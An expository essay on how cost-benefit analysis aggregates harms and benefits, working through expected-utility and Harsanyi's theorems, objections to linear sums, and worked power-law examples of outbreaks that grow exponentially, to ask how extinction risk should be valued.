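# Linear and non-linear aggregation of harms and benefits when the stakes are existential

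## How cost-benefit analysis adds harms to benefits

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging a decision by expressing its good and bad effects in a common unit, usually money, and comparing the totals. Governments use it to choose between roads, railways, safety rules and pollution limits. When an effect is uncertain, the analyst multiplies its value by its probability and adds the result to the rest. An option passes if its benefits exceed its costs.

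The same arithmetic appears in arguments about far larger dangers, such as asteroid impacts, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and misaligned artificial intelligence. Some of these could cause an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A common objection is that *linear aggregation* can't adequately account for such a harm. Linear aggregation scores an option by adding its harms and benefits, each multiplied by its probability, with a constant value per unit. The objection combines several separate claims, which are easiest to distinguish in a small case with ordinary numbers.

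### A railway crossing

The US Department of Transportation uses invented projects to train grant applicants. In one, from its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), an applicant wants $50 million to improve two miles of track and separate a road from the railway it crosses. Seven people have died at the crossing in the past ten years, and trains delay 1,000 cars a day by an average of two minutes each.

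The analyst begins by describing two futures, one with the project and one without, and counts only the differences between them. The project would save each car two minutes, or a thirtieth of an hour. Multiplying that by 1,000 cars a day, 1.52 people per car, $21.80 per person-hour and 365 days gives a saving of $403,155 a year. The example also assumes that the project would prevent every future death at the crossing. Preventing 0.7 deaths a year, at $13.7 million each, adds a benefit of $9.59 million a year.

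Money that arrives later counts for less, so the analyst discounts every sum by 7% for each year after 2024. After discounting, construction in 2027 costs $40.8 million and ten years of benefits are worth $57.3 million. The project passes with a net gain of $16.5 million and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4.

Preventing deaths accounts for 96% of the yearly benefit. With five deaths in the past decade instead of seven, the project would barely pass, and with four it would fail. The ratio also depends on the discount rate, and would be about 1.7 at the 3.1% rate that USDOT (2024) had told applicants to use.

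The figure of 0.7 deaths is an *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical year has a 50% chance of no deaths, a 35% chance of one, a 10% chance of two and a 5% chance of three. The expected number is then 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15, or 0.7. The analyst has ten years of accident records for the crossing, but probabilities are often harder to estimate. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, sets out the same procedure and warns that estimating the probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". It adds that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare and extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic.

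The $13.7 million is the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. USDOT (2013) likewise defines the term as what individuals would pay for small improvements in safety that together prevent one expected death. The number is not the price anyone would put on certain death. It changes with prices and incomes. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, puts it at $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025.

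A total covers only what the analyst puts into it. The crossing example leaves out the lower risk of derailment, among other things. Sometimes policy removes a term. USDOT no longer recommends putting a money value on cuts in carbon dioxide. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency is dropping its practice of calculating the economic benefits to human health when it sets air pollution limits. An effect without a price adds nothing to the money total, however large it is. Leaving it out may be a serious fault, but the analyst could correct it by putting the term back, and the sum would still be linear.

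### Utility and risk aversion

Dollars are a crude unit of value, because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Economists therefore often convert money into utility before they average. A *utility function* is a rule that turns an outcome, such as an amount of consumption, into the number whose expectation the analyst takes. Most work on climate policy uses one family of functions, which Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, write as:

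U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η) when η ≠ 1

U(c) = ln c when η = 1

Here c is consumption, and η (eta) sets how sharply the curve bends. The value of one more dollar is c^(−η). At η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody. At η = 1, the logarithmic case, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, so losing 1% of consumption hurts everyone equally. Taking $10 from a person who lives on $100 then counts the same as taking $1,000 from a person who lives on $10,000.

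The same η is the function's *relative risk aversion*, a measure of how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Formally, it is −c·U″(c)/U′(c), which for this family equals η at every level of c. Suppose a person has even odds of living on $20,000 or $60,000 next year, so that expected consumption is $40,000. The gamble is worth the same as a certain $40,000 at η = 0, $34,641 at η = 1, and $30,000 at η = 2. The bad outcome matters more as η rises only because the dollars lost there are worth more; each outcome still has a weight of one half.

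The right value of η is unsettled, even within one government. The UK government's Green Book uses an exponent of 1.3 to give extra weight to poorer households, which makes a pound worth about 2.5 times as much to a household on half the median income as to one on the median. The *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 when it compares people today with richer people in the future.

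### Four linear assumptions

With utility in place, the full sum at a single point in time is:

W = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ U(cᵢₛ)

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the utility of every person i in each possible state of the world s, multiplies each total by the probability of that state, pₛ, and adds the results across the states. Someone who calls it linear could have any of four assumptions in mind, and this formula doesn't contain all of them.

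Cost-benefit analysis assumes that each unit of probability counts the same, so lowering the chance of a given disaster from 2% to 1% is worth the same as lowering it from 51% to 50%. The kind of risk aversion just described is compatible with this assumption, because a person can be extremely cautious with money and still weigh probabilities in strict proportion. Someone who rejects the assumption might hold that a one-in-a-million chance deserves more than a millionth of the weight of a certainty, or no weight at all.

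Whether each further death or dollar counts the same is a separate question. The crossing analysis values seven deaths at seven times one death, and would give the same result if all seven people had died in a single minibus. A curved utility function drops the assumption that each dollar counts the same, but official practice tends to keep the equivalent assumption for lives. The UK government discounts effects on life and health at 1.5% a year instead of the standard 3.5%, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

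Analysts who use a constant value per unit know that it applies only within a range. USDOT supplies a money value for widening a sidewalk but recommends it only for sidewalks up to 30 feet wide, since the first six feet help pedestrians more than widening from 30 feet to 36. Beyond that range, USDOT says applicants should describe the benefit in words. The unit value is a slope measured near a particular point, and extrapolating it far from that point can be very inaccurate.

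The crossing's $16.5 million surplus also depends on the assumption that a benefit can always offset a harm, whoever bears it. Drivers and taxpayers are not the same people, and the total doesn't record who ends up ahead. Economists usually defend this assumption with the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The economist Amartya Sen objected, as Zito Guerriero and colleagues recount, that the criterion is redundant if the winners do pay, because everyone is then better off, and unacceptable if they don't, because some people then lose so that others can gain. The objection is stronger when the losses are deaths. Richer people pay more to lower their own risk of dying, so a value of a statistical life set country by country makes one death in Ireland count as much as 76 in Niger.

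An additive rule can still take account of who bears a loss. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) compares two ways of ranking outcomes. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's well-being. The prioritarian rule first passes each person's well-being through a concave function, one that flattens as it rises, and then adds up the results, so gains to the worse-off count for more. Suppose the function is the square root, and a policy raises one person's well-being from 100 to 121 and lowers another's from 16 to 9. The utilitarian total rises by 14, but the prioritarian total stays the same, because 10 + 4 equals 11 + 3. Both rules are additive and impartial, and both count any change that helps someone and hurts nobody as an improvement, but only the utilitarian rule is linear in well-being.

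Lastly, analysts usually judge projects one by one. For a package of projects, USDOT asks for a separate analysis of each one that would be useful on its own, and for an explanation wherever the package is supposed to deliver more than the sum of its parts. A package can also deliver less. New barriers that would halve the deaths at the crossing are worth $4.8 million a year, and the separation that would end them is worth $9.6 million, but the two together are worth only $9.6 million. Separate analysis works when each project is too small to change the conditions under which analysts value the others, and the Green Book says that most government proposals have no perceptible effect on the national economy. But it also says that dividing the social value of a transformational portfolio among its constituent projects is "not meaningful", in a passage that Civil Service World's *Shorter, better,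 fairer, stronger* quotes with approval.

### Exponential harm in a linear sum

None of the four assumptions requires harm to increase linearly with its physical cause. Suppose the mildest flood on a river does $1 million of damage and each further step in height doubles it, to $2 million, $4 million and $8 million. If the probabilities of the four heights are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the expected damage in millions of dollars is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8, or $2.6 million. Damage rises exponentially with flood height, but the expected damage is still a linear sum of the four damage figures, each weighted by its probability.

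To find the expected damage, an analyst calculates the damage at each flood height and then averages the results. Averaging the heights first would underestimate the expected damage by $600,000 in this example, because the average flood is one step above the mildest and does only $2 million of damage. Exponential harm is therefore not, by itself, an objection to expected value, although fat tails (extreme outcomes that become rarer only slowly) can prevent the expected value from being finite.

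### What 515 climate studies do

Climate economists have to make these choices for the whole planet. Their central figure, the social cost of carbon, is the present monetary value of all future damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Zito Guerriero and colleagues used a database of 515 studies with original estimates of this figure to see how the field handles time and inequality. They also reviewed how the field treats risk.

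In principle, a single η determines how much less a dollar is worth to someone who has more, whether she has more because she lives in a rich country, in a richer century, or in a future where things turned out well. In practice, researchers apply η across time, but most of them drop it between people alive at the same time. The standard discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is a preference for earlier well-being as such and g is the growth rate of consumption. Almost 40% of the studies published from 2000 to 2005 gave extra weight to losses in poorer regions, compared with fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025. The rest mostly use average consumption, which treats differences within a generation as linear whatever the utility function.

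Analysts often treat risk the same way, using the utility of the average outcome instead of the average of the utilities. The field calls this risk neutrality. It would treat the income gamble above, with even odds of $20,000 or $60,000, as a sure $40,000.

These choices lower the estimated social cost of carbon. In a growing economy, a higher η lowers the estimate through the discount rate and raises it through inequality and risk, but the common practice includes only the first effect. One study in the review found that weights for poorer regions can multiply the estimate by eight. Another found a mean of $80 a ton at a discount rate of 3% and $308 at 1.5%, yet more than half of the studies from 2015 to 2025 report results for only one rate.

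Such a count can't establish which treatment is correct, and some economists defend separate parameters for time, inequality and risk. But the reviewers rarely found arguments on this point in applied studies. They also caution that the social cost of carbon is a local measure, valid only for small changes in emissions, so multiplying it by a very large quantity of emissions understates the damage.

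These calculations include extinction as a reason to discount the future, not as a harm. The UK's 3.5% discount rate includes 1.0% for catastrophic risk. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics, used 0.1%, which corresponds to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. The reasoning is that damage after extinction harms nobody, so later effects should get less weight the more likely extinction is. This is reasonable for a project like a railway crossing, which doesn't affect the risk. Adler and Treich object that the method treats the risk as fixed, when catastrophic climate change could itself threaten the species. If a policy made extinction less likely, the analysis would not count that as a benefit.

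The alternative is to give extinction a probability and a value, like a death at the crossing, but much of what made the crossing easy to analyse is missing. There is no accident record to supply the probability, and the price of a life comes from small risks to people who expect the world to carry on. After extinction, no winners would remain to compensate anybody. The analyst also cannot treat everything else as fixed, because a change in humanity's chance of survival changes the value of every other project with a distant payoff. Which of the four assumptions fails under these conditions, and why, affects what should replace the sum, because someone who denies that each further death counts the same can still weight each outcome in proportion to its probability.

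## The arguments for a linear sum

A linear sum assumes that each unit of probability counts the same, and this is the assumption with the most elaborate defence. Economists and philosophers have also argued for adding up people's utilities, and for ignoring the spread of possible results when a decision is one of many or when a large population shares the outcome. These arguments rest on different premises, and existential risk makes at least one premise in each harder to defend.

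### What the axioms of expected utility prove

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases.

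The proof constructs the utility function from the person's choices. Suppose a rescue coordinator could save nobody, 10 people or 100. The proof assigns a utility of 0 to saving nobody and 1 to saving 100. By continuity, the coordinator is indifferent between saving 10 for certain and some gamble that saves either 100 or nobody. If that gamble has a 30% chance of saving 100, then saving 10 has a utility of 0.3.

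If an operation has even odds of saving 10 or 100, independence lets the coordinator replace the 10 with the equivalent gamble, a 30% chance of saving 100. The overall chance of saving 100 is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%. Any lottery over these outcomes reduces in the same way to a single chance of the best one. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities.

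Utility need not be linear in lives saved. Ten lives are a tenth of 100, but this coordinator gives saving 10 three-tenths of the utility of saving 100. A colleague who considers saving 10 for certain only as good as a 10% chance of saving 100 treats lives linearly, and satisfies the axioms just as well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation it is legitimate to calculate. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that the axioms don't even require someone who cares only about saving lives to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving 10.

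The theorem has a great advantage when the stakes are existential because its axioms concern a single choice that need not be repeated. The questionable premise is continuity. It implies that some nonzero chance of extinction is small enough to be worth accepting to make the world slightly richer. Some people would reject that trade at any odds. But almost any large policy slightly changes the chance of extinction, so a person who always refused the trade would have to make nearly every decision on the basis of those slight changes.

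The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem, which derives a person's probabilities from her preferences. It assumes that for any outcome there is an act that would produce that outcome in every possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that no act could produce total bliss for everyone in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

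### Harsanyi's theorem

Getting from a linear treatment of probability to a linear treatment of people requires another argument. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955).

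Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that an impartial planner's preferences do too. He also assumed the Pareto condition, under which the planner is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and prefers one if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

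A case with two people, Ann and Ben, shows why. A coin toss decides their utilities in one of two ways:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Ann 10, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Together | Ann 10, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 0 | 5 | 5 |

Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the lotteries, so the planner must be too. Write V(a, b) for the planner's utility when Ann has a and Ben has b, and set V(0, 0) to zero. Since the planner also maximises expected utility:

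½V(10, 0) + ½V(0, 10) = ½V(10, 10) + ½V(0, 0)

V(10, 10) = V(10, 0) + V(0, 10)

The planner's utility therefore splits into a part for Ann and a part for Ben. Each part is proportional to that person's utility. Ann is indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0, and Ben gets nothing either way, so V(5, 0) is half of V(10, 0). Repeating both steps for other numbers gives V(a, b) = αa + βb, where α and β are the weights on Ann and Ben.

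The derivation needs a rich set of outcomes, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) formally defines as an outcome for every possible combination of utilities. Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later authors have proved the result in other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still produce a rule close to a linear one.

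The theorem doesn't settle the size of the weights. Doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change its meaning, so the choice of scale for Ann and Ben affects how much each counts. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that equal weights require a further assumption that gives those scales a meaning. The utilities also need not be amounts of well-being. If Ann is cautious about her own lifespan, each extra year adds less to her utility, so adding up such utilities doesn't give the total years of life.

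The two lotteries in the table also show why catastrophes are a hard case for the theorem. If a utility of 10 stands for survival and a utility of 0 for death, exactly one person dies in the separate lottery, while in the other either both die or neither does. Likewise, a 1% chance that one event kills all eight billion people gives each person the same prospect as eight billion independent 1% risks, which would almost certainly kill about 80 million. If people care only about their own survival, Harsanyi's planner has to be indifferent between the two. Those who think losses are worse when everyone suffers them at once reject this. They judge risks ex post, by the final outcomes, instead of ex ante, by each person's prospects. Harsanyi's defenders can ask on whose behalf the planner would object, since every person is indifferent.

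Extinction also means that future generations never exist. The theorem covers a fixed list of people with preferences, so its Pareto condition doesn't cover losses to people who are never born. To include those losses in the sum, an analyst needs a further principle about the value of adding people to the world.

### Diamond's coin toss

The best-known objection to Harsanyi concerns fairness. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) compared two policies, restated here for Ann and Ben. One gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben nothing, for certain. The other gives the 1 to whoever wins a coin toss. With equal weights, the expected sum is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

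Diamond accepted independence for a person's own choices but not for society's. The planner doesn't mind whether Ann or Ben gets the 1, so independence requires the planner to be indifferent between either outcome and any lottery over the two, which rules out preferring the coin toss.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs, and that welfare economists were not exempt. Defenders of independence can add that a planner who prefers the toss seems to have the same reason to toss again once the coin has landed for Ann, because giving her the 1 is now a certainty, and the planner thought a certainty worse than a toss. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance, but this means that how good an outcome is depends partly on the history of the decision.

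Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, built that idea into the theory. If the description of each outcome includes the fairness of the procedure that produced it, a Harsanyi-type sum can favour the coin toss and avoid Diamond's criticism. But the sum must then count fairness as well as lives or consumption.

An event that kills everyone affects Ann and Ben equally, so Diamond's objection has little direct bearing on extinction. But it still threatens linear aggregation indirectly, because if a planner may care about how chances are distributed, social choices need not satisfy independence, which is one of the premises of Harsanyi's proof.

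### Many choices and the law of large numbers

An older argument for maximizing expected value is that it works out well in the long run. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent, identical gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value of a single gamble.

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a case that shows the effect. Charity A saves one person for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, or 10 in expectation. A donor who chooses B once will probably save nobody. Over 100 such choices, A saves 100 people, while B has a 63% chance of saving at least 1,000. Over 500 choices, B has a more than 99% chance of saving more people than A. The argument supports risk neutrality about lives themselves, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not. But the number of choices has to be large relative to the odds against success. If the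 chance of success were one in a billion, a donor would need something like a billion choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to relying on long-run averages. People make many important decisions only once or a few times, the results of different choices are often not independent, and even a very high probability of a good average is not a guarantee. Existential risk makes the first two problems much worse. Suppose each use of a technology brings a large benefit and a 1% chance of extinction. After 100 uses, humanity has only a 37% chance of having survived. A failed donation loses only the money donated, but extinction prevents all later choices, so there is no long run in which outcomes could average out.

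One answer, which Zhao gives in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, is that each moral decision belongs to a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value chosen throughout the series. To the extent that this preference should guide each choice in the series, we should maximize expected value in the single case too. The argument is persuasive for a health ministry or a charitable foundation. It is less persuasive when one decision has higher stakes than all the others combined, because good results elsewhere cannot then make up for a bad result there.

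Others reply that humanity faces extinction only once but has many separate ways to make it less likely, and that these form a portfolio. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10%, and each of 1,000 projects would lower it by a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone who dismisses each project because it has only a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction would dismiss all 1,000, and so give up a one-in-100 chance of preventing it.

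This is a good reply to anyone who ignores small chances one at a time. It is less successful at showing that the law of large numbers applies. Charity B's successes each save different people, so the total saved becomes more predictable as they accumulate. But all 1,000 projects protect the same world. Together they reduce the risk to 9%, and humanity still either survives or doesn't. The projects could also fail together, for example if they all depend on the same mistaken theory of where the danger lies.

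The law of large numbers also requires a finite expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence may support assigning the value of humanity's future a probability distribution with no defined expected value, such as a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very fat tails. The average of a million draws from a Cauchy distribution is as unpredictable as a single draw, so even endless repetition would not make the average predictable.

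### Spreading a loss over a population

Governments have a further reason to ignore risk. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that when a government spreads a project's result over enough taxpayers, the social cost of its risk shrinks towards zero, so officials can judge the project by its expected net benefit alone.

Suppose a project will gain or lose $1 million with equal probability, and taxpayers with logarithmic utility each live on $40,000 a year. If 1,000 of them share the result, each gains or loses $1,000 and would pay about $12.50 to avoid the gamble, or $12,500 in total. If a million people share it, each gains or loses $1, and together they would pay about $12.50. Each person's share is inversely proportional to the number of people, but the amount each would pay to avoid the risk falls with the square of that share, so the total shrinks as more people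 share the risk.

Arrow and Lind's result depends on dividing the loss among many people. A catastrophe that costs every person $1,000 costs each of them the same whether the population is a thousand or a million. A million people who each faced an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000 would together pay $12.5 million to avoid the gamble. Arrow and Lind also assumed that a project's returns are unrelated to people's other income, but a global disaster reduces everybody's income together. Humanity can't pass the risk to somebody else either. A life insurer can pay out because most of its customers survive the year, but no outside party could collect premiums from humanity and compensate it for extinction.

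Defenders of expected value can concede all of this, because Arrow and Lind were defending risk neutrality about money. An analyst who averages utilities instead of dollars has already counted the cost of risk. Averaging utilities also tends to favour prevention. With logarithmic utility, if a disaster cuts people's consumption from $40,000 to $10,000, an extra dollar is then worth four times as much to them as a dollar today. A plain sum of expected dollars therefore undervalues a project whose benefits come mainly in bad times. This reasoning works only for disasters with survivors, because logarithmic utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the value of extinction has to be set in some other way.

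### Background uncertainty

Tarsney defends something close to expected value without relying on long runs or the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The argument starts from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another in this sense if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a better chance. In one of Kosonen's examples, even odds of saving one life or three dominate even odds of saving one life or two. Hardly anyone thinks it is rational to choose a dominated option.

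On its own, the principle is as permissive about lives as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Tarsney found that it becomes much stronger for people who care about the total value in the world and are very unsure how much value there is apart from the effects of their own choice.

Suppose the choice is between doing nothing and a gamble with even odds of saving two lives or causing one death. For any level of total value, measured in lives, saving two lifts the total to that level or higher if the background value was up to two lives below it. Causing one death drops the total under the level if the background value was less than one life above it. The range of backgrounds where the gamble helps is therefore twice as wide as the range where it hurts. So unless the probability density of the background changes by more than a factor of two within three lives, the gamble improves the chance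 of reaching every level. It then dominates doing nothing, however cautious the person is. This requires a widely spread background whose tails thin out no faster than exponentially.

With only modest uncertainty about the background, stochastic dominance agrees closely with expected value in ordinary gambles but leaves more freedom to depart from it in long shots. Tarsney supposes that someone is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value, and considers an option with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The option has a higher expected value than doing nothing once the chance of saving them exceeds 25%, and it becomes stochastically dominant at 25.2%. If it could save 2,000 people instead, a chance of 0.025% is enough for expected value, but dominance requires 0.3%, about twelve times as much.

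Tarsney then applies the result to a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The chance needed for dominance is roughly one divided by the width of the range that holds the middle half of the background probability. Tarsney thinks this range is at least a billion lives wide, since nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings it contains. That would put the threshold at or below about one in a billion, and each of the 1,000 projects in the portfolio above has a chance well above that. If the chance is 10⁻³⁰, saving the one life is permissible even if preventing the catastrophe would allow the 10⁵² future lives that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated.

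Tarsney uses a thought experiment to defend the idea, which may seem absurd, that ignorance about distant galaxies should affect a decision on Earth. Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a magic box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands. Neither option now guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance than the other option of reaching any given total.

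Existential risk strains the premise of independence. The background must be unrelated both to the choice and to how it turns out, but extinction would change much of what people value. Someone who cares only about humanity therefore has a much smaller background than someone who also cares about beings in other galaxies. The values of humanity's future and of life elsewhere are also not independent for a person who is unsure whether conscious life is good on balance, because that doubt applies to both. Tarsney replies that giving even a little weight to the total value of the universe is enough to give the background its wide spread.

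Tarsney also assumes that the value of an option adds to the value of the background. This is natural for someone who already thinks the billionth death counts as much as the first, but someone who denies that could accept every step about dominance and still reject the linear sum.

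## When harm grows exponentially while probability falls

All the arguments for a linear sum assume that the sum has a value. In the flood example it did, because there were only four possible heights. When severity has no upper limit, the expected harm is finite only if probability falls faster than harm grows. It can therefore be infinite even when the worst outcomes are almost impossible.

### Two exponential rates

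Suppose an outbreak kills 10 people if health workers contain it at once, and each day of delay doubles the eventual number of deaths. Write h0 for the initial 10 deaths, x for the number of days before containment, and k for the growth rate, which is ln 2, or 0.693 a day, when deaths double daily. The harm is then:

H = h0·e^(kx)

Suppose also that health workers have the same chance of containing the outbreak on any given day, however long it has lasted. The chance that it lasts longer than x days is then e^(−λx), where λ (lambda) is the rate of containment. To find the chance that the harm exceeds some level h, convert h into the number of days the outbreak needs to reach it:

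P(H > h) = P(x > ln(h/h0)/k) = e^(−λ·ln(h/h0)/k) = (h/h0)^(−λ/k)

This is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given level of harm falls by the same factor each time that level increases tenfold. The factor is 10 raised to the power λ/k, which is called the *tail exponent*. The factor is 100 if the exponent is 2, but only about 3 if it is 0.5.

The expected harm weights the harm at each duration by the probability density of that duration:

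E(H) = ∫₀^∞ h0·e^(kx)·λ·e^(−λx) dx = h0·λ/(λ − k) when λ > k

When λ is less than or equal to k, the integral grows without limit, so the expected harm is infinite. At λ = k, each extra day adds the same amount because the harm doubles in the time it takes the probability to halve.

This way of producing a power law is well known in physics. Newman derives it in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* and describes a version by Reed and Hughes, who considered anything that grows exponentially until it is ended by a random event with a constant chance per unit of time. They suggested that variations on the argument may explain the sizes of cities, incomes and biological groups. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), the argument is powerful because it explains a surprising pattern with exponential relationships, which arise more naturally. *On the Emergence of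 a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* (2020) shows that the power-law tail also survives when daily growth varies at random, as long as very high growth rates are rare enough and the ages of the outbreaks have an exponential tail.

### From 10 deaths to 8.3 billion

An outbreak can't kill more people than there are. With 8.3 billion people alive, daily doubling from 10 deaths reaches extinction after 29.6 days, and a cap at that point makes the expected number of deaths finite at any rate of containment. Write a for the tail exponent λ/k and R for the ratio of the cap to the initial harm, which is 830 million:

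E = h0·(1 + ln R) when a = 1

E = h0·[1 + (R^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)] when a ≠ 1

| Tail exponent | Daily chance of containment | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Share from extinction | Deaths in an outbreak of average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁷ | 20 | almost none | 16 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 830 million | 215 | 5% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1 in 28,800 | 576,000 | 50% | 74 |

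The totals differ so much because the expected deaths come from different parts of the range. With an exponent of 2, outbreaks that kill between 10 and 100 people contribute 18 expected deaths, and each further tenfold step contributes a tenth as much as the one before. With an exponent of 1, every tenfold step contributes the same 23 deaths. With an exponent of 0.5, each step contributes about 3.2 times as much as the one before, so nearly all the expected deaths come from outbreaks close to the cap.

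The exponent therefore also determines how much the expected harm depends on the value assigned to extinction. Suppose an analyst counts extinction as 100 times worse than 8.3 billion deaths, to allow for future generations. The expected harm stays at 20 deaths if the exponent is 2, but rises to the equivalent of about 1,200 deaths if it is 1 and 29 million if it is 0.5.

Faster containment reduces expected deaths far more than a milder start does. Raising the daily chance of containment from 29% to 50% cuts expected deaths from 576,000 to 215, whereas lowering the initial toll from 10 deaths to 5 cuts them only to 407,000. A linear sum can represent this as long as the analyst includes the exponential growth.

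The example also assumes that the same law holds up to the cap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs separate analysis, because people live far apart in different circumstances and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Suppose that for such reasons no outbreak could kill more than 90% of people. With an exponent of 0.5, the expected deaths would fall by only 5%, to 547,000, but the chance of extinction would fall from one in 28,800 to zero. A curve fitted to smaller disasters can therefore estimate expected deaths well and still be very wrong about the chance of extinction.

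### Other laws for the time to containment

A constant daily chance of containment is a convenient assumption, but the chance could rise as governments respond or fall as hospitals and laboratories become overloaded. Suppose instead that the number of days follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected harm without a cap is then:

E(H) = h0·e^(kμ + k²σ²/2)

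If the length of an outbreak is normally distributed and deaths grow exponentially with length, the expected number of deaths is finite whatever the growth rate. The logarithm of the normal density falls with the square of the length, while the logarithm of the number of deaths rises only in proportion to the length, so the probability eventually falls faster than the deaths rise. With a mean of five days and a standard deviation of three, the median outbreak kills 320 people, the expected number of deaths is about 2,800, and the chance of extinction is about one in 10¹⁶. But the longest 2% of outbreaks account for half of the expected deaths.

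If the number of days itself follows a power law, the expected harm without a cap is always infinite, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of the number of days. The economist Martin Weitzman's model of climate catastrophe has this structure. With a cap, the expected harm depends heavily on the exponent. If the chance of an outbreak lasting longer than x days is 1/x³, for durations over one day, extinction has a chance of about one in 26,000 and contributes 319,000 expected deaths. If the chance is 1/x¹⁰, extinction contributes about 0.00002 expected deaths. The uncapped sum is infinite in both cases, so an infinite expected harm isn't enough to show that the danger is large.

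### Average cases and missing tails

Some results that people blame on expected value come from calculating it wrongly. A common shortcut is to treat the harm in an average case as the average harm. With a tail exponent of 0.5, the outbreak lasts 2.9 days on average, and an outbreak of that length kills 74 people, but the expected number of deaths is 576,000. Reporting 74 would be the same mistake as averaging flood heights before calculating the damage, but on a much larger scale.

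The general rule is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The proof is short. A convex curve f never drops below its tangent at the mean m, so for every x:

f(x) ≥ f(m) + f′(m)·(x − m)

Averaging both sides removes the last term, because x − m is zero on average, and leaves E[f(x)] ≥ f(m). The exponential function is convex, so when harm grows exponentially with x and x is uncertain, calculating harm from the average x always understates the expected harm.

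Another shortcut is to leave out outcomes that seem too unlikely to matter. Suppose an analyst drops every outcome so severe that the chance of anything worse is below one in 1,000. This removes 3% of the expected deaths when the tail exponent is 2, 68% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 0.5. Some philosophers defend ignoring tiny chances on principle, but an analyst who drops them for convenience has not calculated the expected value.

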